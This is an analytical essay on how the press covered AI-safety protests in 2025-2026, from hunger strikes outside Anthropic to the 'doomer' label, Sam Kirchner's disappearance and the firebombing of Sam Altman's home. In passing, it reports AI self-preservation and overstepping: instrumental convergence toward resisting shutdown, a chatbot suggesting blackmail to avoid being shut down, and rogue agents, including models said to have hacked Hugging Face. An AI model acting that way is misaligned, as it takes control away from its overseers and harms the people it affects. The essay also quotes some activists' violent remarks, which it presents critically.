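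Callender also wanted the warning to explain "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals may find the same steps useful, such as acquiring resources or preventing people from switching them off. This is one of the main reasons people like Callender expect advanced AI to be dangerous even if nobody gives it a harmful goal. TechSpot described the idea accurately in a sentence. Davis described it as the idea that AI can reach its goals in unanticipated ways, which is a different and much less alarming point. Although Gizmodo reported the facts of the strike better, TechSpot gave a better account of the reasons for it.

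Mission Local sent a photographer on 30 November. The picture shows Callender outside the building in an orange jacket, with a sign that reads "Stop doing Really Stupid Idea", a joke on the initials of recursive self-improvement. Gizmodo instead illustrated its article with an agency photograph of Amodei. Pho's report for Mission Local, published on 2 December, got the day count right. Pho used the strike to ask why a movement that talks about the apocalypse is so reluctant to take drastic measures, and early on quoted Callender about the risk of dying.

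If Callender has continued his hunger strike since the latest account of his condition, 5 December is his thirteenth day. A second protester, Sky Parker, joined him early on for a planned four days. On Thanksgiving, several supporters sat with him around a table of empty plates, and he posted a photograph of the scene. Anthropic did not immediately respond to Gizmodo. Callender has said that if the company puts up the warning, he will take the same demand to OpenAI.

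### Does interest fade?

Hunger strikes outside AI companies are no longer new, and some of the coverage reflects this. Decrypt's 2025 headline about Reichstadter, "AI Doomer Still Starving", already sounded a little weary, and it used a dismissive nickname for people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe. TechSpot noted in 2026 that Anthropic's employees had found a hunger striker outside for the second year running. Davis also mentioned the 2025 fasts but left out Reichstadter's second fast, at City Hall. The omission was reasonable in an article about Anthropic, but it suggests that the City Hall fast had not become part of the usual account of these strikes.

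The amount of coverage doesn't show a clear decline. In their first ten days, Reichstadter and Callender each attracted reports from a handful of outlets, most of them technology sites. But reporters did less original reporting on Callender. Business Insider, Futurism, SFGATE and The Epoch Times all spoke to Reichstadter within about nine days, while much of the early coverage of Callender came from his posts or from other articles. Mission Local's report is the main exception. Less original reporting could be a sign of fading interest even if the number of articles holds steady. The comparison is not quite fair, though, because Thanksgiving 2026 fell on the fourth day of Callender's strike, when newsrooms were short of staff.

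Growing interest in the subject over the same period may have made up for the loss of novelty. TechSpot's two reports, both by Rob Thubron (screen name midian182), are an example. In 2025, *Activists launch hunger strikes outside DeepMind and Anthropic offices* opened with the label "WTF?!" and presented two men who took the threat of AI so seriously that they had stopped eating. A year later, Thubron covered Callender under the label "Sounding off" and began by saying that many people were worried about recursive self-improvement and that their concerns were understandable.

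Anthropic had given Thubron reasons to change his tone. In June 2026 the company said that Claude could run a well-defined experiment as well as a skilled researcher, and that a model able to build its own successor could make it easier for people to lose control. In November, Davis reported, it told investors that its technology had passed a threshold that called for precautions against recursive self-improvement. Business Insider's readers mostly had to take Trazzi's word for it in 2025 when he described AI that builds its own successors, while Callender could cite the prospectus of the company he was sitting outside.

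## When are protesters portrayed as doomsday believers?

Reporters who attend AI protests often don't use words such as "doomer", "cult" and "panic". These words seem more common in headlines, opinion pieces and political fights, where they usually describe a whole movement and sometimes the heads of AI companies. The march during Dreamforce in September 2026 was covered both with and without such labels. Torrez described it as about two dozen people expressing their disapproval of AI. Barmann (2026), in *Tuesday Morning Topline*, a preview for the local site SFist, noted that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just endorsed slowing down the AI race. Leslie Eastman called the march "Manufactured AI Panic" in her headline for Legal Insurrection and put "protests" in quotation marks in her summary. Reports that avoid such labels can still be imprecise. "Disapproval of AI" is much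 vaguer than the marchers' demand that San Francisco declare an emergency.

### What "doomer" means

The word "doomer" is older than the public argument about AI. In the 2000s, people on internet forums about dwindling oil supplies used it for those who expected society to collapse. In 2018, users of the message board 4chan made the Doomer a cartoon man in his twenties who smokes, wears a dark beanie and has stopped trying. Journalists then wrote about "climate doomers", some of whom thought it was too late to prevent a breakdown. By the time people used the word in arguments about AI, it already suggested gloom and giving up.

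People who worry about AI had been talking about doom themselves. "P(doom)", their shorthand for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe, probably dates from a 2009 comment on LessWrong and became widely known in 2023. Fewer seem to have embraced "doomer". *Some reasons to not say doomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that people who fit the word are mostly called doomers by others, and argues that the label turns a belief, which evidence can change, into an identity that people defend. The writer had assumed that a doomer was someone who put the chance of catastrophe above about 80%, but people they asked at a party understood the word differently.

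In the online explainer *What is an "AI doomer"?*, "doomer" can mean someone who thinks extinction from AI is plausible enough to be worth preventing, highly probable, or inevitable and not worth fighting. Sam Altman would count in the mildest sense, because he signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, thinks extinction is highly probable. Few protesters can think extinction is inevitable, because they would then have little reason to march or fast.

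Some reporters use "doomer" as shorthand and explain it. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* introduces an article for MIT Technology Review that begins, "It's a weird time to be an AI doomer." The article defines doomers as a small but influential community of researchers, scientists and policy experts. The reporter interviewed the eminent AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

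Other uses are harder to classify. The subheading of Wong's *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (2025), in The Atlantic, called the doomers "more panicked—and harder to dismiss", which is both a jibe and a concession. Wong also described a drift towards fatalism and quoted Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, as saying "We've run out of time" to put adequate safeguards in place. Edesess's China Daily column, *Profound confusion vexes AI 'doomers'* (2026), put "doomers" in quotation marks but still called them confused. By October 2026, a Fortune headline used "AI doomerism" without quotation marks, as the ordinary name for a belief (Hong, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil*, 2026).

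### How the industry and its allies use it

Company leaders and their political allies mostly use "doomer" against opponents. When the Leading the Future network launched in August 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that it would mostly share the position of David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, who had criticised "AI doomers". The network's press release was about innovation and competition with China. By April 2026, according to a Washington Post report in The Philadelphia Inquirer, committees backed by Meta, OpenAI and technology figures close to President Trump were calling the AI safety community "doomers" and accusing it of promoting regulation that would favour Anthropic.

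Sacks went further and blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' negative feelings about AI. This explanation is doubtful because Seismic's research had ranked existential risk last among the public's worries about AI.

The suspicion about Anthropic is better supported. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported that Anthropic had given $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety. Leading the Future, the pro-AI super PAC, had $31.5 million left at the end of June, after passing $20 million to allied committees. So both sides of the election fight had corporate money. But the donation doesn't make Anthropic an ally of the people who fast outside its office to get it to stop its work on AI.

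The label may also mean little to ordinary voters. An industry committee spent millions opposing Alex Bores, a New York Democrat who had written an AI safety law and was running for office in Manhattan. *Consider supporting Alex Bores*, a post by a supporter, mocked the committee for mailing quarrels from technology Twitter to people who had never heard the word "doomer". The supporter is not a neutral judge of the committee's adverts, but voters could understand the accusation he describes, that Bores secretly worked for the AI industry, without knowing what a doomer is.

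In September 2026 the people accused of doomsaying included chief executives. After Amodei called for a slowdown, Nvidia's Jensen Huang appeared in a video whose title included "The Doomer Hoax" and "Superintelligence is Here". Huang told Trump, who joined by phone, that the president "saw through all of that", according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang tells Trump the president 'saw through' AI doomsaying*. In an interview for CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"* (2026), Huang called the predictions irresponsible and unscientific, and suggested that people such as Altman and Amodei must have ulterior motives for making them.

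Hong applied the same test to Huang, writing that keeping AI development at full speed helps Nvidia sell chips. Hong added that more security against rogue AI agents would also sell chips, and that Nvidia had just released software to contain such agents. Huang's position was narrower than the word "hoax" suggests, because he put the chance of the world ending in 2030 at zero but accepted that AI systems could exceed the authority people gave them.

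### Weiss-Blatt's complaint about the press

Some critics think the press has been too kind to the doomers. In June 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published a 7,000-word essay with a section called "Why the panic?". *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'* (Shin, 2023) quoted him as saying that he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington. Calling people panicked or hysterical describes their state of mind and doesn't answer their arguments. Andreessen (2023) also argued that people own and control AI as they do any other technology, but the protesters doubt that people can keep control of it.

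Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, has developed the complaint about the press in the most detail. Her early version, *The AI Doomers' Playbook* (Techdirt, spring 2023), was openly insulting. It defined a doomer as someone who makes up scenarios without evidence, has consumed too much science fiction, believes that only he and a chosen few can stop AI, and wants money for it. She thought Yudkowsky met every criterion and the AI critic Gary Marcus did not. Most marchers wouldn't either, since few claim that only they and a select group can stop AI.

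Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, also by Weiss-Blatt, makes a more careful case. She argues that editors run too many frightening stories because they attract readers, and that reporters quote the warnings without explaining where they came from. She traces the warnings to two overlapping movements. Rationalists, who gathered around LessWrong and Yudkowsky's writing, try to improve their reasoning. Effective altruists try to do the most good with their money and careers, and many came to regard AI as the most pressing problem. Weiss-Blatt says that reporters rarely mentioned the movements' biggest funders: Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook; Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype employee; and Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur later convicted of fraud. She wants journalists to say who is giving the warnings, which ideas shaped them and who funds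 them, and to give more space to views between utopia and apocalypse, but she doesn't ask them to denounce the warnings.

Her evidence that the press amplifies fear is mixed. She cites an analysis of British coverage in early 2023 in which only 13% of headlines were about positive uses of AI, but the other headlines may have been about cheating or jobs rather than extinction. She also reports that a Guardian article on worst-case scenarios had five times as many readers as one on best cases, but that compares only two articles. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund found that reporters linked AI more closely with danger after ChatGPT launched, which supports her claim better. She bases her claim that reporters leave out the movements on her own search for coverage, and gives no count.

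Even so, readers have good reason to want this background. Most of them can't assess a technical argument about superintelligence, so they go by who believes it. Agreement is stronger evidence when people reached the same conclusion separately than when they learned it on one forum. Weiss-Blatt quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, as saying that ideas from the site had heavily influenced the leaders of at least four of the five biggest AI companies. If he is right, a warning from an AI company's chief executive may be less independent of the activists than it looks.

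Some protesters also hold views close to what the label implies. Stop AI's slogans have included "AI Will Kill Us All", and Sam Kirchner said in a 2024 podcast that a criminal record wouldn't matter if everyone was going to be dead soon. Weiss-Blatt (2026) complained in *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance* that a documentary presented Yudkowsky as one expert among many without mentioning his more extreme proposals. Yudkowsky had written in Time that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Viewers would want to know that when deciding how far to trust him.

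In a December 2025 article, Weiss-Blatt added that Stop AI had raised its limit. The group's original website warned of doom from any model trained with more than 10^23 arithmetic operations. Stop AI later proposed a cap of 10^25, with life imprisonment for anyone who broke it, and dozens of models have since passed that limit too. The absence of disaster is strong evidence against the claim that disaster was certain above the limit, but much weaker evidence against the claim that it was possible. Still, the group ought to explain why it raised its limit a hundredfold, and reporters could reasonably ask it to.

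Weiss-Blatt's account of a rich, coordinated movement fits some groups better than others. By her own description, Stop AI was a loose group of volunteers without billionaire backing, and it once told a questioner that it was poor. In her Freethink essay, she also gives up too early on whether the doomsday scenarios are valid. Readers need to know whether AI could kill them, however the people warning them came to believe it. She says that the scenarios are full of holes and that their validity hardly matters any more, because the believers care about keeping the story going.

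### From "apocalyptic religion" to "cult"

Critics were comparing AI doomism to religion as early as 2023, when Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said it was becoming hard to tell apart from "an apocalyptic religion". Tobi Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, complained that doomerism was well funded and said, "Like all cults, it's recruiting". Weiss-Blatt repeated his remark in December 2024 and compared the movement to "other doomsday cults", in which the strain of expecting the end wears people down.

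In autumn 2026, writers applied the word "cult" to both the AI safety movement and an AI company. Gyges (2026), in the newsletter post *AI Safety Is Mostly A Sex Cult In Berkeley, California*, used it to dismiss the fear of AI, and wrote that everyone in AI safety outside a core group was "in effect, a smokescreen" for that group. No evidence could count against this claim, because it treats people with no connection to the group as part of its cover. A month later, d'Ancona (2026), in *Inside the cult of Anthropic*, a column for The New World, applied the word to the company that protesters had been picketing. d'Ancona, who apparently shares the fear of AI, accused Anthropic of bringing an AI apocalypse closer while making pious claims about preventing one.

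*Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan, 2026) makes a harsh but more specific criticism. It alleges that the rationalist community fostered salvation stories, abusive experiments and race science, and argues that this history matters now that former members are asking for the public's trust on AI. The history does matter for judging those people and the institutions they run, but it has little to do with somebody who joined PauseAI after reading a resignation letter in September 2026. People usually call a group a cult because its leader controls the members, cuts them off from outsiders and makes it hard to leave. Protest groups that recruit online, argue in public and lose founders every year or so don't fit that description well.

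### What the label leaves out

A critic can reject the protesters' priorities and explain where their ideas came from without labelling them, as AlgorithmWatch does in *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025). The organisation says it takes long-term risks seriously, but that superintelligence gets too much attention while existing models urgently need governing. It traces the protesters' ideas to effective altruism and longtermism, which gives great weight to the distant future, and says that both have gaps when applied to politics. A PauseAI supporter could argue with each of these points, but could only deny the label "doomer" or shrug it off.

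The label can also give the wrong idea of why people are protesting. Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* described a small crowd outside OpenAI chanting against robot war and state surveillance, with "the mundane and the apocalyptic" side by side. These protesters' slogans were about what governments might do with AI. Protesters with Irreplaceable and Pull The Plug had other complaints, such as data centres and copyright.

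Critics who suspect a hidden motive behind warnings of AI doom are mostly not writing about protesters. Wallens (2026) argues in *Red Lines* that technology industrialists' talk of a rogue AI apocalypse conceals reactionary aims. From the opposite political side, Dragu (2026) asked in *Is the AI Doomer Wave a Genuine Alarm* whether the warnings were an excuse for global control. Marcus objects for a different reason in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, blaming the doomers for making AI companies more powerful than they deserve to be. A chief executive may well gain from describing his product as terrifyingly powerful, but it's harder to see what a hunger striker would gain, especially one who wants the product withdrawn.

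Some writers treat the resemblance to older prophecies as a reason to discount the warnings. Thelot, in *The AI Apocalypse*, finds them less useful for making policy than as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties". Such anxieties may help explain why the story grips people, but they don't determine whether it is true. People have also feared plagues since ancient times, and some plagues came. In 2026 there was also evidence about AI, such as the reports Hong mentioned of rogue agents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face. These incidents don't show that AI will kill everyone, but they make it harder to say that the protesters' fear of losing control comes only from science fiction.

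Prominent scientists share at least part of that fear, and Futurism quoted Michaël Trazzi in March 2026 as saying that the heads of the AI companies do too. Weiss-Blatt could reply that the executives got the fear from LessWrong. But Habryka's list of people the site influenced includes Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, who credited Yudkowsky with getting him to work on artificial general intelligence. If coming from an odd community discredits the warnings, it should also discredit some of the companies' ambitions. Background on the community would be as useful to readers in stories about new models as in stories about protests.

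Even academic critics can make the warnings sound like prophecies by overstating their certainty. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) says that *AI 2027*, a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, asserts that superintelligence will almost certainly destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade. Wong, by contrast, described it as a detailed hypothetical scenario.

### The Zizians

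The Zizians are a small, loosely connected group around a blogger known as Ziz. Ziz had been involved in the Bay Area rationalist community, feared hostile AI and held radical views on animal rights. In 2019, police arrested four of the group at a masked protest against the Center for Applied Rationality, a rationalist training organisation. The group became national news after a US Border Patrol agent died in a shootout in Vermont in January 2025, and reporters connected it with earlier killings in California and Pennsylvania. Weiss-Blatt discussed the Zizians in a December 2025 article about the protest group Stop AI. She called them a doomers' "murder cult", said their story was far more extreme than Stop AI's, and hoped such things would remain rare.

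The comparison with the Zizians has some basis, because they and some of the protesters drew on the same online writing about AI and believed everyone's survival was at stake. Somebody with that belief could decide violence was justified, and protest organisers would be foolish to ignore the possibility.

But "doomers' murder cult" implies that the group killed to stop AI, even though the victims included a landlord who had been in a dispute with people in the group, the parents of one of its associates, and the border agent, none of whom worked on AI. The group's only well-known protest was against rationalists. Weiss-Blatt offers no evidence that any Zizian belonged to PauseAI or Stop AI, both of which started after the first killings. PauseAI lets strangers join and publishes its rules, and as Goldman reported for Fortune (2026), it rejects even nonviolent lawbreaking.

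The comparison is weaker still because there are so few Zizians. If there were a dozen, and they all came from a group as large as the 20,000 or more people who joined PauseAI's British campaign in September 2026, they would make up less than one in a thousand of that group. A reporter can infer almost nothing from their killings about how many people who fear AI would kill. The Zizians may be more useful for studying what can happen in a small, isolated group with an intense leader, whatever its members believe about AI.

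### One report under two headlines

The Philadelphia Inquirer ran the Washington Post's April 2026 report on AI safety campaigners under the headline "Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity". The Genetic Literacy Project, a science website, published an excerpt under a headline that began "Viewpoint — AI doomsday projections" and went on to ask whether social media would "save us or make the panic worse". The word "Viewpoint" presented a news report as opinion, and the phrase "make the panic worse" implied that there was already a panic.

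Suppose an editor removes "doomsday" and "panic", and replaces "doomers" in the excerpt with "people who warn about AI". Its readers would still learn these things:

- Campaigners are spreading videos about the dangers of AI, which could cause trouble for political committees that want fewer restrictions on the industry.
- Some of the campaigners want an immediate halt to work on superintelligence.
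- Most AI experts see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the whole species.
- An OpenAI executive blamed the rhetoric of people who warn about AI for an attack on Altman's home.

The sentence about experts is the strongest point against the campaigners, and it doesn't need the label "doomers". It needs a source, though, because the Post cites no survey for it. It is also only about *imminent* danger, so an expert could agree with it and still want a pause. Replacing "doomers" with "people who warn about AI" changes the sentence about the attack more, because "doomers" sounds like a definite group, whereas the replacement makes a reader wonder which people and what they said.

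The excerpt also left out some facts that didn't fit its headline well. An ellipsis replaced the statement that most Americans support government rules for AI. The excerpt also omitted the Post's disclosure of its partnership with OpenAI and the finding that the public ranks existential risk last among its worries, which is hard to reconcile with a panic. Removing the labels wouldn't restore any of this or explain why the campaigners think AI could kill people. The full report doesn't explain much of their reasoning either. It comes closest in a brief account of the experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down.

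## How did threats and an attack change coverage of the peaceful groups?

For the first two and a half years of the protests, critics who feared violence from the protesters had little evidence except the protesters' words. In December 2024, for example, Nirit Weiss-Blatt asked on Twitter whether Stop AI was creating the next Unabomber, a reference to the American who killed three people with homemade bombs in a campaign against modern technology. She recalled the question a year later in Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*. By then OpenAI had locked down its San Francisco offices over an alleged threat from Sam Kirchner, one of Stop AI's founders. In April 2026 a 20-year-old from Texas allegedly threw a firebomb at Sam Altman's home. PauseAI and Stop AI both said he had never been a member, but reporters still asked them to account for him.

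### The disappearance of Sam Kirchner

WIRED broke the story of the lockdown on Friday 21 November 2025. A member of OpenAI's communications team had told staff on Slack that a man from Stop AI had "expressed interest in causing physical harm to OpenAI employees". Just before 11 that morning, someone had called 911 about a man allegedly making threats near the company's offices. In an archived police radio recording, the speaker named a suspect and said he might have bought weapons to use at other OpenAI sites. OpenAI told employees to take off their badges as they left and to avoid clothes with its logo. Later, a senior member of its security team wrote that there was no sign of "active threat activity". WIRED did not name the man, and noted that he had announced hours earlier that he was no longer part of Stop AI.

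Stop AI named him the next day in a public statement. The group said that Kirchner had assaulted another member who refused to give him access to its funds, and that he had made statements renouncing nonviolence. The victim was afraid that he "might procure a weapon" and use it against people who work at AI companies. Stop AI said it had told the police and expelled him. But it also said that he had accepted responsibility later that day, that members had not thought he had a weapon or could get one, and that it knew of no specific threat. On the Friday morning, members found his home in West Oakland unlocked and empty. Remmelt Ellen, another Stop AI activist, wrote "I hope he's alive" and said that Kirchner had left his laptop and phone behind.

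The allegation became more definite over the next two weeks. In early December The San Francisco Standard, as quoted by Weiss-Blatt, reported that callers had told police on 21 November of a threat to go to several OpenAI offices and "murder people". Police were warning that Kirchner could be armed and dangerous. The Atlantic then published a long profile of him. Futurism's *Anti-AI Activist on the Run as Police Warn That He's Armed*, which summarised the profile, reported that callers had warned that he had threatened to buy high-powered weapons and kill people at OpenAI.

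The callers may have heard something from Kirchner that Stop AI had not heard when it wrote its statement. But the reports don't name them, and some may have been passing on the same colleague's fear. Nobody in these reports claimed to have seen him with a weapon. Stop AI had alerted both the police and the big AI companies. *You can't trust violence*, an essay on LessWrong, describes its writer's own calls to warn AI companies' security teams about him. If OpenAI's information came from these warnings, the Slack message, the police alert and the group's statement all go back to a few worried people in the movement, and together they are much weaker evidence than they look.

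Kirchner's colleagues disagreed about how dangerous he was, and some seem to have been unsure themselves. Stop AI said in its statement that he might be a danger to himself or others. Members later told The Atlantic that they didn't think he was a danger to the public and were more worried about his health. They guessed that he was staying out of sight because he felt hurt and embarrassed. But Matthew Hall, the leader he had allegedly beaten, recalled him saying that the "nonviolence ship has sailed for me".

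He was still missing when Goldman wrote about the group in April 2026. At the press conference before Wynd Kaufmyn's trial, Gazetteer SF asked her about him, and she turned to the livestream camera and begged him to get in touch.

### Activist, extremist or missing man

Most of the early reports drew on WIRED's article and Stop AI's statement, so new facts explain little of the difference in their wording. In *OpenAI Locks Down Office After Violent Threat*, Wilkins called the man an "anti-AI diehard" and wrote that it was perhaps only a matter of time before heated rhetoric reached the real world. Two months earlier, also in Futurism, Wilkins had written warmly about Guido Reichstadter's hunger strike. Unlike many other reports, the new article still cautioned that it wasn't clear whether Kirchner had made the threats.

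Gizchina's *Anti-AI extremists' violent threats force OpenAI to lock San Francisco office* (2025) is about one man, although its headline refers to "extremists". The article calls him a "zealot" from "the StopAI unit", which makes a small volunteer group sound like a militia. The Register had earlier counted four full-time StopAI members and about 15 part-time helpers.

City Journal, the magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute, used the headline "A Cofounder's Disappearance—and the Warning Signs of Radicalization", which suggests that the man was both missing and dangerous. The article described the danger as a disaffected young person in a community that "keeps ratcheting up the moral stakes", and compared him with people obsessed by climate change. But it also credited Stop AI for publicising the cofounder's disappearance and alerting the police, and said none of the conditions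 it described was unique to anti-AI activism.

By December, Futurism's headline said that Kirchner was "on the run" and that police were warning he *was* armed and dangerous, while the Standard had reported that he *could* be. "On the run" had some basis, because he had missed a court hearing in the blockade case on 21 November and a judge had issued a warrant for his arrest. But it was still a guess, since he had left his phone behind and his friends were not sure he was alive.

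The same article shows how easily suspicion of one group can spread to another. It called the Zizians a cult and "a more extreme example of an AI skeptic group", then began the next sentence, "Another is Pause AI". This wording makes PauseAI, which bans illegal protest, sound like another extreme group. The writer probably meant only that it was another sceptical group, since the rest of the sentence describes its aims quite neutrally.

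PauseAI US had tried to prevent this. Its statement after the lockdown said that Stop AI was completely separate. It also disclosed a link that a hostile reporter could have used, a joint protest with Kirchner at OpenAI on 12 February 2024, when he was organising under the name "No AGI". The statement said that organisers check the signs at PauseAI US protests and turn away any with words or images that might suggest violence, such as blood, and that a volunteer makes sure nobody blocks the pavement. Stop AI's statement, by contrast, ended with a message to Kirchner and the words "We will NEVER pause. We WILL win." A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum thought this ending was really inappropriate on a day when hundreds of people were afraid Kirchner might hurt them.

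### The attack on Altman's home

The firebombing left a fuller public record than the lockdown because the suspect was in custody within hours. *Criminal Complaint* (Villalobos, 2026) sets out the FBI's case in a sworn statement. At about 3.37 a.m. on 10 April 2026, Daniel Moreno-Gama allegedly threw a lit Molotov cocktail at two neighbouring houses that Altman owns, setting fire to the top of a driveway gate. At about 5 a.m. he reached OpenAI's headquarters, where he allegedly hit the glass doors with a chair and told security staff that he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Nobody was hurt.

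Police found kerosene, incendiary devices and a three-part document on him. The first part, "Your Last Warning", allegedly said that he had killed or tried to kill Altman, and listed the names and addresses of apparent AI executives, board members and investors. The second was about "our impending extinction". The third was a letter to Altman in case he survived. Villalobos didn't mention PauseAI or Stop AI, but this doesn't prove that investigators found no connection, since an agent's statement needs only enough facts to justify an arrest.

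Reporters found Moreno-Gama's connection to PauseAI online. According to PauseAI (2026), he had joined its public server on the chat platform Discord about two years earlier and had posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, but moderators had flagged one as ambiguous and warned him. He had no role in the group, and PauseAI objected that a few commentators online were calling him a "PauseAI activist".

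eWeek's *Sam Altman Attack Suspect Warned AI Could 'Lead to Human Extinction'* gave more of what he wrote. He used the alias "Butlerian Jihadist", after the war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels, and called the development of AI "a race to the grave". The most widely quoted message, from 3 December 2025, was "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." It sounds ominous after a firebombing. Before one, it could have come from somebody urging people to write to Congress.

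PauseAI banned Moreno-Gama's account after the attack, and a moderator began deleting his messages. The Decoder reported in *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026) the group's explanation that deletion was part of its standard procedure for a ban. Without that explanation, the deletions could easily have looked like a cover-up. The Decoder's headline presented Moreno-Gama as guilty before any trial.

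Goldman quoted Stop AI's reply, which said that the man had joined its public forum, introduced himself and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" After a firm "yes", he stopped posting, several months before the attack. The exchange shows the group enforcing its rule, but also that someone had raised the subject of violence on its forum and then gone quiet.

Outlets ran an Associated Press report on the case under different headlines. The text of Lozano and Oyekanmi's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026) never uses the word "doomer", but Fortune's headline called the accused man "a 20-year-old AI doomer". The public broadcaster OPB published much the same text as *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026), a headline that states only the accusation. Fortune's readers first met him under a label that also covers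 nearly everyone who marches with PauseAI.

The report itself was careful about the movement. It included PauseAI's account of the 34 messages, with the ambiguous one, and a condemnation of the attack from the Future of Life Institute. The institute had published *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026) on the day of the attack. But the report did not explain the federal charge of possessing an "unregistered firearm", so many readers must have pictured a gun. Federal law counts a Molotov cocktail as a firearm, and Villalobos had described a Molotov cocktail. Police learned of an actual gun two days after the attack, when a housekeeper found one in a hotel room registered to Moreno-Gama.

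The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026), a Washington Post report, described Silicon Valley figures who accused AI's critics of inspiring political violence. In a milder official statement, OpenAI condemned violence against anyone on any side and called robust debate an important part of a healthy democracy. Altman wrote that "fear and anxiety about AI is justified", but asked people to tone down their rhetoric and tactics.

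### The case in court

Moreno-Gama faces state and federal prosecutions. On 5 May he pleaded not guilty to two state counts of attempted murder and nine other state charges, which together carry 19 years to life in prison, according to The Next Web (2026). His lawyers called the incident "a property crime, at best". Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* reported that his public defender, Diamond Ward, had already accused prosecutors of exploiting a vulnerable young man's illness to win a billionaire's support. Ward said Moreno-Gama has a history of autism and mental illness and had been working at a pizzeria and attending community college.

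Ward told the court that the defendant started seeing a psychiatrist in February 2026. His medical record would be the best evidence of his state of mind, but Ward and the prosecutor disagreed about how much of it the defence had to hand over. Courthouse News reported the prosecutor's complaint that most of one doctor's report had arrived blacked out.

Ward also told reporters, according to Newsday, that the accused man had been "publicly advocating for peaceful measures" against the dangers of AI. She presumably meant to help him, but the statement is awkward for the protest groups because it describes him as a peaceful campaigner who then fell ill. It is also hard to reconcile with the document, in which he allegedly wrote of advocating that others kill.

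In June, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) repeated a San Francisco Chronicle report that police were looking for a young woman who had phoned the suspect's hotel two days before the attack to ask for a late checkout. If she helped him plan the attack, her identity could matter a great deal to the argument about who influenced him. But asking for a late checkout is very thin evidence of a conspiracy, and the headline gave it a lot of weight.

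The court heard on 8 July that Moreno-Gama had a diagnosis that could qualify him for mental-health diversion, which is treatment instead of prosecution. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported that the defence was not pursuing diversion for the time being, although Maxwell had written a month earlier that it was. Ward said that Moreno-Gama had acute psychosis at the time of the alleged attack. A judge set the preliminary hearing for 19 August, when prosecutors must show that they have enough evidence for a trial. The outcome of that hearing is unclear.

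### How Fortune handled guilt by association

Goldman's article in Fortune appeared five days after the attack and dealt with the two protest groups rather than the suspect. According to its headline, they were "facing questions". Holly Elmore's account suggests that many of these came from reporters. When she landed in Washington for a peaceful demonstration on Capitol Hill and meetings with members of Congress, people were asking her about a man who had attacked Altman's house. She told Goldman that she felt "really smeared" by the connection.

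Goldman gave the groups' denial in the second sentence, so nobody could read far without learning that the suspect was not a member. The next paragraph began with "Still" and moved on to his Discord posts and Stop AI's past protests. The article then quoted people in this order:

1. Elmore, on the suspect's slight contact with PauseAI.
2. Weiss-Blatt, on Elmore's own talk of doom and its possible effect on young followers.
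3. Mauro Lubrano, a lecturer at the University of Bath who studies anti-technology extremism, on the difference between violent groups and those that want regulation or a pause.
4. Elmore again, on throwing out Stop AI's founders.
5. Stop AI's written statement, then Valerie Sizemore, one of its five leaders.
6. Lubrano and Weiss-Blatt again, with opposite advice.
7. Elmore, who had the last word and predicted that it would get harder to paint everyone "with one brush".

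This is quite different from the protest paradigm, in which police and officials define the event. Goldman quoted no prosecutor or company executive, and she quoted a protest leader first and last. The outsider who defended the groups was a specialist in extremism, though in Hallin's terms consulting such a specialist could be a sign that reporters are pushing a group towards deviance.

The choice of subject still did some damage, because an article about whether two groups bear any blame for a firebombing associates them with it even if every sentence is fair. Goldman's history of Stop AI runs from Kirchner's alleged threat through Reichstadter's hunger strike, his bridge protest over abortion and the Altman subpoena, as though each led to the next. But a hunger striker hurts nobody else, and few people would think a subpoena helped cause a firebombing. The article also left out the message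 that PauseAI had flagged as ambiguous, which the Associated Press had mentioned two days earlier. Sceptics of PauseAI would want to know that the sender had worried its moderators, and its defenders would want to know that the moderators had acted.

Readers learned almost nothing about what PauseAI wanted from Congress that week. The article mentions Elmore's demonstration mainly as background to the questions.

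### Does talk of extinction make people violent?

Weiss-Blatt argues that apocalyptic rhetoric can radicalise "young, anxious followers, looking for purpose" without any explicit call to attack anyone. She doesn't accuse Elmore of advocating violence. In Techdirt she collected statements by Stop AI's founders that make her claim hard to dismiss. Reichstadter wrote in September 2024 that if people took precautions in proportion to the danger, many developers of AGI "would have a bullet put through their head". Kirchner wanted a prosecutor to charge OpenAI's executives with the attempted murder of eight billion people, and said of his cause, "I'm willing to DIE for this." John Sherman, whose podcast had promoted that remark, deleted the episode after Kirchner disappeared and publicly begged him not to do anything violent.

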